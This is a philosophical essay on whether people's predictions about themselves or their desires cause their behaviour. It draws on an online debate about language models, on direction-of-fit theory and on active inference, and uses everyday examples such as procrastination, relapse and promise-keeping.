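# Self-Prediction and Desire as Causes of Human Behaviour

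## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

People form expectations about what they will do. Someone who has skipped the gym for a month, for example, expects to skip it tomorrow. People also want things, and most explanations of behaviour, both everyday and economic, start from what a person wants. People usually expect to do what they want to do, so it seldom matters which of the two causes the behaviour, except when they conflict. If expecting to do something can make people do it even when they don't want to, then a change in how they see themselves could change their behaviour without any change in their wants or rewards. Otherwise, a person's self-image mostly reflects behaviour that their wants produce, and changing the behaviour requires changing those wants or the rewards behind them.

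Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have each studied parts of this question. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the innate drives behind human motivation, and Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and AI, compared the two answers in an online exchange.

### The exchange

The dispute arose from an essay in which Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that people will find AI easy to control. Byrnes replied on 1 December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, arguing in part that brains learn differently from language models, the programs behind chatbots. One of his examples was imitation. A language model imitates human writing because that is mechanically what it does, whereas people imitate each other "because they want to, i.e. because of the history of past reinforcement" (Byrnes, 2023). He has a longer argument for this, about how a brain gets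 from watching an action to performing one. He added that brains keep expectations and desires separate as a basic feature of their design. He called this obvious common sense and dismissed the free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience that he takes to deny it.

Sotala replied in a comment under the post that he agreed "in some sense". But he objected that people conflate prediction and desire in various ways, and that it can be misleading to say they want what they end up doing. He gave two kinds of example. In the first, taken from another user's post, people under extreme stress act out a bad outcome they have fixed on. In the second, people in therapy come to describe themselves differently and then behave differently. He claimed more generally that much human behaviour comes from "LLM-ish predictive models of how someone like them would behave" (an LLM is a large language model),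 and referred readers to his earlier post on "human LLMs" for more examples.

Neither man cited an experiment at this point, so their claims are best read as hypotheses. Their positions are also closer than they look. Sotala grants that people have a system of desires on top of whatever prediction they do, and that the brain has mechanisms which promote some predictive models over others. He objects that Byrnes seems to deny LLM-like prediction in humans altogether, but allows that the phrase is vague and that they may be using it differently. Byrnes accepts that brains predict. In the post, he says that a person watching somebody else computes predictions of the sights and sounds to come. But he denies that such a prediction turns into an action in the direct way that a language model's prediction turns into text.

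Byrnes's reply did not settle the matter, because it addressed a different question. He wrote that technical discussions of AI safety depend on the algorithm as a whole, and that it is not very helpful to ask whether an algorithm has a particular component. He worried that somebody might decide that language models are fairly safe, combine one with open-ended reinforcement learning, and assume without checking that the new system is fairly safe too. That is a reasonable worry about AI, but it neither concedes anything about people nor rebuts Sotala. Someone who wants to know why a person acted has to ask what a particular component did.

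In her own comment, Belrose went further than Sotala and denied that there is a clean divide between beliefs and desires. She said that common sense and neuroscience both recognise that the two get mixed up all the time, but she cited no study. If she is right, it will be indeterminate whether an expectation or a desire produced some acts. There can still be clear cases of each, and Sotala's own claim requires some, because two things can be conflated only if they differ.

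### The terms, and a case to try them on

It is Saturday, and a woman has a tax return due on Friday. The forms are on the table. She thinks "I am lazy" and does not start.

She believes the deadline is Friday, and a letter from the tax office announcing an extension ought to change her mind. She also wants to get the return done. A desire is a state that moves a person to make the world match it, and it persists when the world does not match, so the blank forms are no reason for her to stop wanting them filled in. She may well have a competing desire to stay on the sofa.

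Reinforcement is learning in which a reward or punishment that follows an action or plan changes how likely the person is to choose it again. Relief can be a reward, so if she feels it each time she puts the forms back in the drawer, she may become more likely to put them back again. Reinforcement happens over time, whereas a desire is something she has now. The "i.e." in the sentence about imitation conflates the two.

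"I am lazy" belongs to her self-model, her stored information about what she is like and how she tends to act. Predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors, has a technical version of this idea. On this theory, her brain needs a model of her because she is one of the causes of what it senses. When she turns her head, for example, the view changes. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* (Venter, 2018) discusses an account by the philosophers Hohwy and Michael in which the self-model covers the body as well as character traits, biases, reaction patterns, desires and intentions. On that account, a desire can be a state that moves her, and it can also be an entry in her self-model, which could be wrong. She might sincerely describe herself as someone who wants to be on top of her paperwork when she has very little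 desire to be.

Venter thinks this account treats the self too much like any other object, known only from outside. Her example is a person who reaches for a coffee mug while looking in a mirror. The person could be wrong about whose hand the mirror shows, but not about whose arm they feel moving. "I am lazy" seems much more like a judgement about the hand in the mirror. A flatmate who had watched the woman for a year could reach the same verdict from much the same evidence, and could be just as unfair.

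A self-prediction is an expectation, conscious or not, about how one will act. Everyone has self-predictions, but they need not affect behaviour. A forecaster who expects rain does not cause it, and the woman may likewise expect an idle Saturday simply because her Saturdays are usually idle. The dispute is over when a self-prediction helps to cause the act it predicts.

### Why language models came into it

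A language model that has only been pretrained acts by predicting. In pretraining, engineers run a very large body of writing through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the piece of text that came next. To get new text, they supply an opening. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a simple procedure draws one, favouring the more probable ones, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

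Suppose a language model is given the opening "She was a lazy woman. On Saturday the tax forms lay on the table, and she". It will probably continue by having her leave them there, because the word "lazy" makes that continuation more likely, not because the model prefers idleness. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* makes the more general point that for such a model there is no difference between expecting the next piece of text to be "a" and wanting it to be "a", or if there is one, it is complicated, disputed and nowhere explicit in the code. Further training on human ratings loosens the tie between prediction and output, although Byrnes thought in 2023 that most of a model's inclinations still came from pretraining.

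Sotala suggests that something in people works a little like this. Kind (2025) goes much further in *Humans Are Voids Too*, a speculative essay on a personal blog. Kind suggests that people may treat themselves as one of the many humans whose behaviour they can predict, so that to speak is to predict what one will say and then say it. Kind imagines a game in which a player predicts her own next words, says them, and wins if the prediction was right, so she cannot lose. Kind also uses this idea to explain cognitive dissonance, the finding that people who act against their attitudes under pressure often shift those attitudes to fit. In Kind's account, people who have seen themselves act a certain way make themselves easier to predict by carrying on. Psychologists have other explanations of the effect, which the essay does not rule out.

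One of Kind's illustrations, ordering coffee the way somebody else would, is more useful, partly because it supports both sides. Most people can do this, so a model of a person can evidently supply what somebody says. But the customer chose whom to imitate, and she is in the queue because she wants coffee. The model filled in the details of an act that a desire started. Kind also accepts that emotions and ingrained patterns of thought constrain people, and that somebody of average intellect cannot talk like a genius by predicting that she will.

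*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) gives a general reason to be wary of comparisons like these. It uses the term "LLMorphism" for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model, and argues that chatbots may be making this belief come to mind more easily. Chatbots produce human-sounding language, and people infer from the similarity that their own minds work the same way. This is a bad inference, since very different processes can produce similar sentences. Kind's essay is more open to this criticism than Sotala's comment, because Sotala starts from puzzling things that people do and uses the language model to describe them. His claim that a stored expectation about what one is like can help produce an act, whether or not one wants the act, also doesn't depend on the comparison.

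### The same Saturday, described twice

On the self-prediction account, the woman sees the forms and expects someone like her to leave them until Thursday night, because her self-model includes "lazy" and memories of similar Saturdays. She hardly considers starting now. She picks up her phone because that is what comes next on a morning like this. She wants the return done the whole time, and she may not be enjoying the phone much.

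On the desire explanation, she avoids the forms because they are dull and she is afraid of finding out what she owes. In past years, putting them off brought immediate relief, while any penalty for lateness came months later, so the relief reinforced her avoidance. This morning, her desire to avoid the forms is stronger than her desire to have them finished. The thought "I am lazy" may be a fair comment on her behaviour, and may even comfort her, but it does not cause the behaviour, because she would still be on the sofa without it.

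Both explanations fit everything an onlooker could see, including the thought itself. They differ on what would have happened without the thought or without the relief.

### Origin, maintenance and trigger

The stories also conflict less than they seem to, because "why didn't she start?" can be at least three questions: what first produced the behaviour, perhaps decades ago, what has kept it going since, and what set it off at ten o'clock this Saturday.

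The answers need not match. Suppose that as a child she put off her homework because it bored her, and a parent called her lazy. Reward then explains the origin. Over the following years, each delay brought relief and more evidence that the parent was right, so reward and self-image together kept the pattern going. By now the self-image alone may be strong enough to cause a delay, even with a task she would not mind. The order could also be reversed. A teacher mistakes a hearing problem for laziness, and the child believes the teacher and stops trying. Thirty years later, the relief of avoidance alone causes the delays, although the person still believes the old label.

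Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people confuse levels in this way when they insist that a language model is basically a next-token predictor (a token is a piece of text). People are also, on some levels, products of an optimising process and predictors of their own sensory input. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction, but that does not mean a woman doing her taxes is trying to reproduce at that moment. Similarly, the fact that a behaviour was rewarded in the past does not show that a desire is causing it now.

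Byrnes's claim that people imitate because of past reinforcement is mainly about the behaviour's origin. It is very broad, because he adds "directly or indirectly", and it would be hard to find a learned behaviour with no reward anywhere in its history. The phrase "because they want to" adds a claim about the present, which past reinforcement alone cannot establish. Sotala's claim is mainly about what triggers the behaviour. The officers and therapy clients in his examples have an expectation that is active when they act, and he can accept that rewards helped to create it. Both could therefore be partly right about the woman on the sofa. Reinforcement may have built her habits and self-image, and her self-image may be what stops her this morning.

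It is harder to tell how much reward and self-prediction each contribute to maintaining a habit. Suppose a woman habitually puts things off, and doing so stops being rewarding. The relief fades, the fines arrive promptly, and she dislikes every minute of the delay. If reward sustains the habit, the habit should weaken, though perhaps slowly. If self-prediction can sustain it, the habit could last a good while longer, because each wasted Saturday still confirms her belief that she is the sort of person who wastes them.

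## How to tell a prediction about oneself from a desire

To find out whether the woman's wasted Saturdays come from what she expects or what she wants, we first have to tell the two apart. Her words don't help much, because "I'll end up leaving it until Thursday" could be a forecast or a plan, and she may not know which. A philosophical distinction called direction of fit helps.

### Direction of fit

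Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If both men do their jobs, their lists end up identical. The lists differ in where the mistake lies when one of them doesn't match the basket. If "butter" is on the shopper's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be silly to correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should cross it out.

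Anscombe was writing about intention and didn't use the phrase "direction of fit", but later philosophers used her example to distinguish beliefs from desires. A belief is like the detective's list because it should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list because the world should change to match it.

Michael Smith turned this claim about what ought to change into a claim about what does change. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes and criticises his 1994 definition. Let p stand for any statement, such as "the tax return is finished". A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive that perception, and it disposes the person to bring p about. Seeing the blank forms on the table would remove any belief that the return was finished,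 but not the woman's desire to finish it.

*A State of Besire* (2021) notes that philosophers still disagree about which version to prefer. Smith's is more useful for explaining behaviour, because an observer may be able to check whether a state went away.

Sobel and Copp think that Smith's proposal fails as a definition, partly because it relies on the word "perception". Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but still believe that the road is dry. An appearance removes a belief only if the person accepts the appearance as accurate. Accepting it means having a belief, so the definition of belief is circular. Sobel and Copp also give counterexamples. Fred stays sure that it won't rain even though he admits that the black clouds make it look as if it will. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning, so she stops wanting them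 to win when she sees them losing. By Smith's definition, Fred's confidence looks like a desire and Sue's support looks like a belief.

The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain what beliefs and desires are. It matters much less to someone who already has both concepts and only wants a sign of which is present, as fever is a sign of infection but not the infection itself. Fred and Sue still matter to that person, because they show that the sign can be wrong.

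Self-predictions raise a further difficulty because they are about the future. If a man predicts on Wednesday that he will smoke on Friday, nobody can yet see that he won't. Until Friday, the only evidence against his prediction is indirect, such as his record in similar weeks, and he can reasonably dispute how much it proves.

### Whether a belief can move anyone

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that belief never motivates without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as still the dominant view, although a number of prominent philosophers reject it. Sinhababu defends a strong version. He claims that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state, and that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. If he is right, the thought "I am lazy"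 can lead the woman to decide to stay on the sofa only in combination with a desire.

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, discusses Roberta, a student who sees a film about the plight of textile workers, comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and starts promoting a boycott for a few hours a week. Sinhababu thinks her shock at the film is evidence that she already wanted others not to suffer. May argues instead that the belief could have produced her desire to help without any earlier desire. Both agree that she wants to help by the time she acts.

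Thomas Nagel raised a serious objection in 1970 to giving much weight to that kind of agreement. Suppose that a man saves money because he thinks it will make him happier in old age. It is then true that he wants to be happy in old age, but this may only be another way of saying that the thought of old age moved him. The desire follows logically from the fact that he acted for that reason, and it need not have been a separate cause. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that the objection defeats at most one bad argument for the Humean theory. It does not show that anybody has ever acted without a causally active desire, and it assumes that "desire", in ordinary use, isn't a causal notion, which Pigden denies.

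Pigden is right about how little the objection proves, but it is still a useful warning. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare similarly warn that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every act has a desire behind it. "She stayed on the sofa, so she must have wanted to" would be true by definition. Byrnes's claim that people imitate each other because they want to is only interesting if they could have imitated each other without wanting to. So there should be some evidence for a desire besides the act it is meant to explain.

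The Humean theory is also more compatible with self-prediction as a cause of behaviour than it seems, because it only covers what people do for reasons, and a person's mind can also cause behaviour that isn't done for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. An expectation could cause behaviour in a similar way, and a Humean could accept this without changing the theory. Some of what people do under extreme stress, one of Sotala's examples, may be like this.

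### Four things "I will do X" can mean

Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, discusses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." One student, when asked why, answers that he has failed every other exam in the class. He was making a prediction, because his answer gives evidence that he will fail. Another student answers that she really wants to annoy her parents, which is a reason for failing, so she was expressing an intention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Anscombe as holding that a statement about one's own future action expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting.

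For the question of what causes behaviour, prediction and intention are too few categories. "I will do X" can express at least four states:

- An idle forecast. A man with a cat allergy is on his way to dinner with a cat owner and says "I'll sneeze all evening." He will sneeze whether he expects to or not.
- A forecast that causes its own truth. A nervous best man says "I'll stumble over my words", frets about it through the meal, and stumbles because of the fretting.
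- An intention. A woman leaving a party says "I'll walk home." She has settled the matter and turns down a lift.
- A wish. A man says "I'll learn Portuguese one day." He would like this to be true, and he has not bought a book.

The walker's and the would-be linguist's attitudes are both like the shopper's list, which is meant to guide action, but only the walker is committed to acting on hers. An intention is more than a person's strongest desire, because someone who intends to do something has stopped deliberating about it. The two forecasts are like the detective's record, which is meant to match what the shopper does. The best man isn't stumbling in order to make his forecast come true, and he would be delighted if a friend convinced him that he would speak well. Yet his forecast still changes what he does.

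This is the kind of self-prediction that Sotala's claim needs. (David Velleman has a theory on which intentions are themselves predictions of this kind, which would merge two items on the list.)

### Predictions that cannot change

In an online forum argument about predictive processing, a supporter of the theory said that people cannot update some of their predictions, so they can only remove the error in them by changing the world. Another participant objected that these should not be called predictions, because a model is a prediction if someone adjusts it to fit reality and an intention if they adjust reality to fit it. The objector suggested calling the fixed ones "set points", an engineering term for a target such as the temperature set on a thermostat, and the supporter gladly adopted the term.

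Active inference is the theory that organisms act so as to make their own predictions come true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that someone reaching for a mug cannot use a single state to represent both that her hand is by her side and that she would like it to be on the mug. To work as a desire, the prediction "my hand is on the mug" has to persist despite evidence that it is false, so it can't also be a belief that responds to that evidence.

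The objector was right about set points, since a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room is not mistaken about the temperature. But the proposed rule doesn't account for the best man, who would gladly revise his forecast and who acts differently because of it. Refusing to revise a belief also doesn't turn it into a desire. Fred won't give up his belief that it will stay dry, but he leaves his umbrella at home, so he is relying on dry weather rather than trying to bring it about. A third participant in the forum said roughly that people who predict something plan around it, while people who want it keep in mind the ways it could fail to happen and act to prevent them. When somebody clings to "I always fail", what they do with the thought helps show whether it is a prediction or a desire, and it is more likely to be a prediction because many people plan around failing and very few work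 towards it.

### Four tests

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask about a piece of behaviour and the expectation that goes with it:

- The evidence test: does the state give way to contrary evidence?
- The outcome test: does the behaviour stop when its outcome loses value?
- The self-description test: does the behaviour change when only the self-description changes?
- The conflict test: does the person do what they expect even when they want the opposite?

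If a state goes away when the person accepts evidence against it, it is probably a belief. If the person admits that the world doesn't match the state and keeps trying to change the world, it is more likely a desire or an intention. Fred and Sue show that this test can be wrong in either direction, and people also sometimes stop wanting what they have learned they cannot get. Self-fulfilling forecasts are especially hard to test because they lead to the evidence that supports them. The best man stumbles at every wedding, so he never meets contrary evidence, and his belief can look as fixed as a set point. The test also identifies only the kind of state, not whether it causes behaviour. It would correctly classify the allergic man's forecast as a belief, even though that forecast causes nothing.

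Psychologists run the outcome test in the laboratory, for example by letting an animal eat a food until it no longer wants any and then seeing whether it still works to get more. If the behaviour stops, a desire for the outcome was sustaining it. If the behaviour continues, self-prediction could be the reason, but so could a habit that involves no expectation about oneself. The experimenter may also have devalued the wrong outcome. Someone who scrolls through her phone to escape boredom won't stop because the articles get worse. People can also still want something they no longer find pleasant. Yon and colleagues point out that people with drug addictions can expect a substance to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

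The self-description test bears most directly on Sotala's claim. If the behaviour changes while the person's wants and rewards stay the same, the self-model must be among its causes. But it is hard to change only the self-description. A teacher who tells a child that she is tidy also tells her that he approves of tidiness, and she may tidy up to please him, or because the label has given her a new desire to live up to it. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the new description may not have changed the self-model. The woman with the tax forms could repeat "I am organised" all week and still expect to behave as she did before.

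A positive result on the conflict test would be the most striking of all, because desire should have produced the opposite behaviour. It would not by itself show that the expectation caused the behaviour, however, because people seldom have only one relevant desire. A man who expects to finish the biscuits and wants not to may finish them because his desire for them is stronger. He may have expected to finish them because he knows this about himself, in which case his expectation was accurate but did not affect what he did. Ruling this out would require showing either that the competing desire was too weak to explain the act or that the man would have acted differently without the expectation. Showing that he would have acted differently means changing the expectation, which raises all the difficulties of the self-description test again.

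### A smoker who expects to relapse

A man gives up smoking on Monday. He expects to be smoking again by Friday but wants not to be, and on Friday he smokes. This appears to be a positive result on the conflict test.

Anscombe ends her book with this combination, in which "I am going to" expresses a belief and "I am not going to" expresses an intention. Her example is Peter's denial of Jesus, which *Anscombe on How St. Peter Intentionally Did What He Intended Not to* (Hubbs, 2018) examines. Jesus had told Peter that he would do it, and Peter had been determined not to, but Anscombe thought that he did it intentionally. The smoker is in a similar position. If asked why he lit the cigarette, he will probably say that he was desperate for one. He acted against his intention and as he had predicted, but he also acted on a desire, because a craving is a desire.

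The other tests help only a little. If his sister reminds him that he has got through worse weeks than this one and he becomes more hopeful, that shows only that his expectation was a belief, which nobody doubted. If cigarettes stop giving him any relief and he keeps smoking, the cause could be habit or a craving that has outlasted the pleasure.

To tell whether a smoker's expectation of relapse helped cause it, we need to know what he would have done with the same craving and a different expectation. Comparing smokers who expect to relapse with smokers who don't would not tell us, because people with the worst cravings will tend both to expect a relapse and to have one. Researchers would have to lower smokers' expectation of relapse without changing their cravings, and then count the relapses.

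If fewer people relapsed, their expectations could have been contributing to relapse in two ways. A smoker might reach for the packet simply because that is what he always does on the fifth day. Or he might reason that if he is going to be smoking by Friday anyway, there is no point in suffering through Thursday. In the second case, he acts on his desire for comfort and the prediction gives him information, which is how a Humean would expect a belief to work. The self-prediction helps to cause the relapse in both cases, but only in the first does it lead directly to action in the way Byrnes denies.

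### A person who keeps promises

A woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. It is raining and she would much rather stay in bed, but she goes. When her husband asks why, she says "I am someone who keeps promises."

The evidence test is more useful here than it was with the smoker. Her husband could remind her of three promises she broke last year. If she replies that she must be less reliable than she thought, she is treating the sentence like the detective's list and correcting it. If she replies that she had better not break this one, she is treating it like the shopper's list and correcting her behaviour instead. Many people would probably do some of each. To the extent that she does the second, the self-description expresses what she wants to be true of her, and that desire gets her out of bed.

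This desire would make the result of the self-description test ambiguous. If her husband convinced her that she is unreliable, she might well stay at home, either because she no longer expects herself to go or because she no longer has a good record to protect. The conflict test has the same weakness as before, since she wants both to stay in bed and to keep her word.

For the outcome test, suppose she learns that her friend's brothers have already moved all the furniture. If she still goes, she isn't going to move furniture. But she may want to keep her word, and she still has that reason to go. The test would be better if her friend released her from the promise. If she still went, a desire to keep her word could not explain it, though she might go because she likes her friend.

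She may also be going because she believes it is right to keep promises, and her image of herself may have little to do with it. Some opponents of the Humean theory think such a belief can move her directly, and others think it produces a desire that helps to move her. In either case, her motivation should follow her moral judgement. The entry on moral motivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that can be used to test this. Someone who decides that helping a stranger in need matters more than keeping a promise will ordinarily stop being moved to keep it. Suppose she passes a stranger who needs help, judges that she ought to stop, and walks on because she is someone who keeps promises. This rules out her belief about what is right as the cause of her walking on, but the cause could be either a self-prediction or pride in her record, which would be a desire.

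## The theory that wanting is a kind of prediction

Asking whether the woman keeps her promise out of self-prediction or out of pride makes sense only if predictions and desires are different things. Some supporters of active inference, the theory that organisms act to make their predictions come true, think they aren't. In the strongest form of the theory, a desire is a prediction that the body goes on to fulfil. If so, people do everything they do because they predict it, and Sotala's claim about self-images might seem to follow directly.

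The theory that wanting is a kind of prediction has trouble explaining why people so seldom fulfil the predictions they dread, and the version that best explains choice contains something that works very much like a desire. The theory is most convincing about arm movements and hunger, which are very different from people's opinions of themselves.

### How a prediction moves a hand

Suppose a woman's hand is lying on a table and her brain predicts that it is 10 cm further forward, touching a mug. The signals from her muscles and joints match the hand's actual position, so they conflict with the prediction. Her brain can remove this mismatch, called a prediction error, by revising the prediction or by moving the hand to the mug.

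Which of these happens depends on precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or to sensory evidence when the two conflict. (In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance, so a steadier source gets more weight.) The brain's estimate of where the hand is comes from a weighted average:

estimate = (precision of prediction × predicted position + precision of senses × sensed position) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

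Suppose the prediction has a precision of 4 and the senses a precision of 1. Her brain then estimates that her hand is at (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 8 cm, when it is still at 0. This expectation travels down to the spinal cord, where reflexes contract the muscles until the signals from the arm match it. When the hand reaches 5 cm, the estimate is 9 cm. When it reaches 10 cm, the movement has removed the error, and the prediction, the estimate and the hand's actual position all agree.

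If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the senses a precision of 9, the estimate is (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 1. If her brain then replaces its prediction of 10 cm with this estimate of 1 cm, the reflexes have only 1 cm of error left to remove, so her hand hardly moves.

The first calculation depends on an unstated assumption that the brain keeps predicting 10 cm while the hand is moving. If the brain replaced 10 with 8 and kept revising in the same way, the prediction would move back towards the hand, and the two would meet short of the mug. A prediction that works as a command therefore has to stay fixed despite evidence against it.

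The estimate of 8 is also wrong, and the theory works only if it is wrong. This is why Yon and colleagues deny that one state can be both a belief about the hand and a desire to move it. They explain that precision is zero-sum, so any weight the brain adds to the prediction is taken from the senses. On this theory, then, people must partly suspend their perception of a movement until it is over. Yet someone whose reach is disturbed halfway can correct it, which requires her to perceive where her hand is while it is still moving. In a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Colin Klein considers the literal reading, on which people act because they hallucinate that they have already reached the goal, and calls it absurd.

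Yon and colleagues accept that people reach goals by reducing errors, and that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire. They deny only that every level could lack this distinction. That seems right, because a spinal reflex can work with one number, but someone correcting her reach for a mug needs two, one for where her hand is and one for where the mug is.

### Hunger as a prediction error

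A hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food. The ordinary explanation is that it wants food and has learned that the lever provides it. In the simplest version of active inference, the rat predicts that it isn't hungry and cannot revise this prediction. Its empty stomach contradicts the prediction, so the rat can remove the error only by eating. As Yon and colleagues summarise the view, the rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry.

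In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call this version optimistic predictive processing, because the animal predicts what is good for it: a full stomach, enough water, a body temperature of about 37 degrees. They also describe how an early simulation, from 2009, produced such predictions. The researchers first showed the agent the correct sequence of moves without letting it intervene, then let it act, and it reproduced what it had seen. The agent had no reward signal, but the researchers had chosen which sequence to show it, so the simulation doesn't explain where an animal's good predictions come from when nobody has shown it the solution.

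The philosopher Andy Clark has defended the optimistic version at greatest length. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), he argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, and that some of those predictions are positioned to cause actions. On this view, a single kind of state plays the roles of both belief and desire. As Junker and colleagues explain the proposal, someone who wants coffee predicts what she would be sensing if she were already drinking it, and the strength of her desire is the precision of that prediction.

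In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst distinguishes two things this theory could mean for ordinary explanations of behaviour. Desires may exist and have turned out to be predictions, much as water turned out to be H2O. In that case, the woman with the tax forms still stayed on the sofa because she wanted to. Alternatively, the prediction may cause the act, and what we call desire may be only a feeling that comes with it. Dewhurst quotes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who writes that action comes from reducing prediction error "rather than what the agent wants to do", which sounds like the second view. Clark prefers to redefine desire rather than get rid of it.

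The theory is attractive partly because it might explain where goals come from. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark complain that ordinary explanations tend to be circular, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably. (Karl Friston is the neuroscientist who developed active inference.) They suggest instead that some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through repetition, because a person picks them up from parents and friends, or because things have been going better than expected. On this account, a hunger striker fasts because her political expectations temporarily have more precision than her expectation of being fed.

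That list of influences is useful, but someone who believes in desires could accept all of it and say that repetition, upbringing and success change what people want. The theory would improve on that account only if we could find out how precise the hunger striker's expectations are without first seeing that she refuses to eat.

It is also unclear whether the most basic predictions are predictions at all. In a blog post, *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Clark considers a man in a famine who consciously expects to stay hungry but looks for food anyway. Clark suggests that some part of the man's brain may be unable to stop predicting food. But he adds that such "predictions" seem more like structural features of the body, closer to the way skin heals than to a forecast. If that is right, the man's expectation about himself is that he will go hungry, and something else makes him look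 for food.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

If people act to reduce prediction error, they should find the most predictable place they can, such as a dark, silent room, and stay there, but nobody does. Thornton, Friston and Clark set out this "dark room problem" in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, and it has become the standard objection to the theory.

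On the optimistic version, a person in the dark room gets hungry, her prediction of a full stomach becomes more and more wrong, and eventually she has to leave. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone reply by imagining a room with a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. Every bodily prediction would then come true, but most people would still want to get out.

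A defender can add more optimistic predictions, so that people also expect to see friends and go for walks. Sun and Firestone think this reply relies on desire, because a prediction counts as optimistic only if the person wants what it predicts, and people want different things. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation where someone else would predict a feast. Listing the predictions needed to explain a person's behaviour therefore amounts to listing her desires.

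Van de Cruys and colleagues had already claimed that the list of predictions isn't arbitrary. They say that once we describe an organism's body and surroundings, and give it expectations about the states it must stay in to survive, everything else it does must follow from reducing error in the long run. This would be an achievement, since nobody could then add predictions to suit the case. But their letter doesn't derive any particular human preference this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive the ascetic's preferences from the conditions of survival.

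Another reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that a person who reduces error over the long term will accept surprises now, because what she learns from them improves her later predictions. That explains why a child explores. Sun and Firestone object that this leaves open whether "the long term" is a day or a lifetime, and that it fits some behaviour badly whatever the length. People replay songs they know by heart. A patient with a terminal illness takes the trip she has always wanted, although she will have little time to use what she learns.

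I think the dark room objection refutes only the claim that reducing prediction error is people's only motive. It doesn't refute a theory in which people have a long list of fixed predictions.

 It does show that such a list would need an explanation of its own, and desire is the obvious candidate.

### Expecting to drink too much

Sun and Firestone's other objection bears more directly on self-prediction. Suppose a woman going out for the evening predicts, knowing herself, that she will drink too much. If predictions cause people to fulfil them, this one should make her drink, because each glass she refuses adds to her prediction error. Once she has warned her friends, they should expect her to drink too much as well and start buying her drinks. Instead, people leave their cards at home and ask a friend to keep an eye on them. Similarly, someone who expects her candidate to lose an election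 doesn't canvass for the opponent.

Sun and Firestone consider two ways to defend the theory. One is that the woman is mistaken about her own predictions and actually expects to stay sober, but that would make people implausibly ignorant of their own minds. The other is that her real prediction is "I'll overdrink, or I'll take steps to prevent it." The theory must then explain why she takes those steps, when overdrinking would fulfil the prediction just as well.

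*Controlled Optimism* appeared before this objection and doesn't answer it directly, but it offers material for a reply. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that whether a state works like a belief or like a goal continually changes with how confident the person is that she can attain the expected state by acting. They also say that predictions about bodily sensation are especially able to trigger movement. A defender could therefore say that "I'll drink too much" is an abstract forecast with little influence on the arm's movement, while the prediction of waking up with a clear head has more.

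This explains how a prediction can fail to cause action, but not why the sober prediction should be the one that succeeds. If the more confident prediction caused the action, the woman should overdrink, since she knows from experience that she can. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that brains start with unwarranted confidence in *favourable* outcomes, but Sun and Firestone were asking what makes an outcome favourable. Junker and colleagues similarly object that if she can raise or lower the precision of her predictions to suit her purposes, the explanation still depends on those purposes.

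The woman who leaves her cards at home acts on a self-prediction, but in the way the Humean theory describes, because the prediction informs her and a desire motivates her. Anyone who thinks self-images cause behaviour has to allow for cases like hers. Sun and Firestone make an exception for "clinical self-sabotage", so their objection allows that some people, in some states, do what they dread because they expect to do it. It rules out only the idea that a strong expectation is generally enough to make someone act on it.

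### Predictions that must both stay and change

The hand reached the mug only because the brain kept its prediction. Klein uses this requirement to argue that fixed predictions can't replace desires. Junker and colleagues report the argument using the example of a thirsty person who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water." To make her get up and drink, the prediction has to survive the evidence of her dry mouth, but it should change at once if she learns that the water is contaminated.

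On this theory, a woman's desire for water is her prediction that she drinks when thirsty. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for revising beliefs, can't explain both why this prediction survives a long walk without water and why she refuses contaminated water. If ordinary evidence could change the prediction, the walk would count against it, and she might conclude that she isn't someone who drinks when thirsty. If ordinary evidence couldn't change it, she would drink water she knew was contaminated. She could predict instead that she drinks when thirsty unless the water is contaminated, but she would also need exceptions for seawater, for someone else's glass, and so on without any obvious end. On the Humean theory, she keeps her beliefs about thirst and water and stops wanting the contaminated water.

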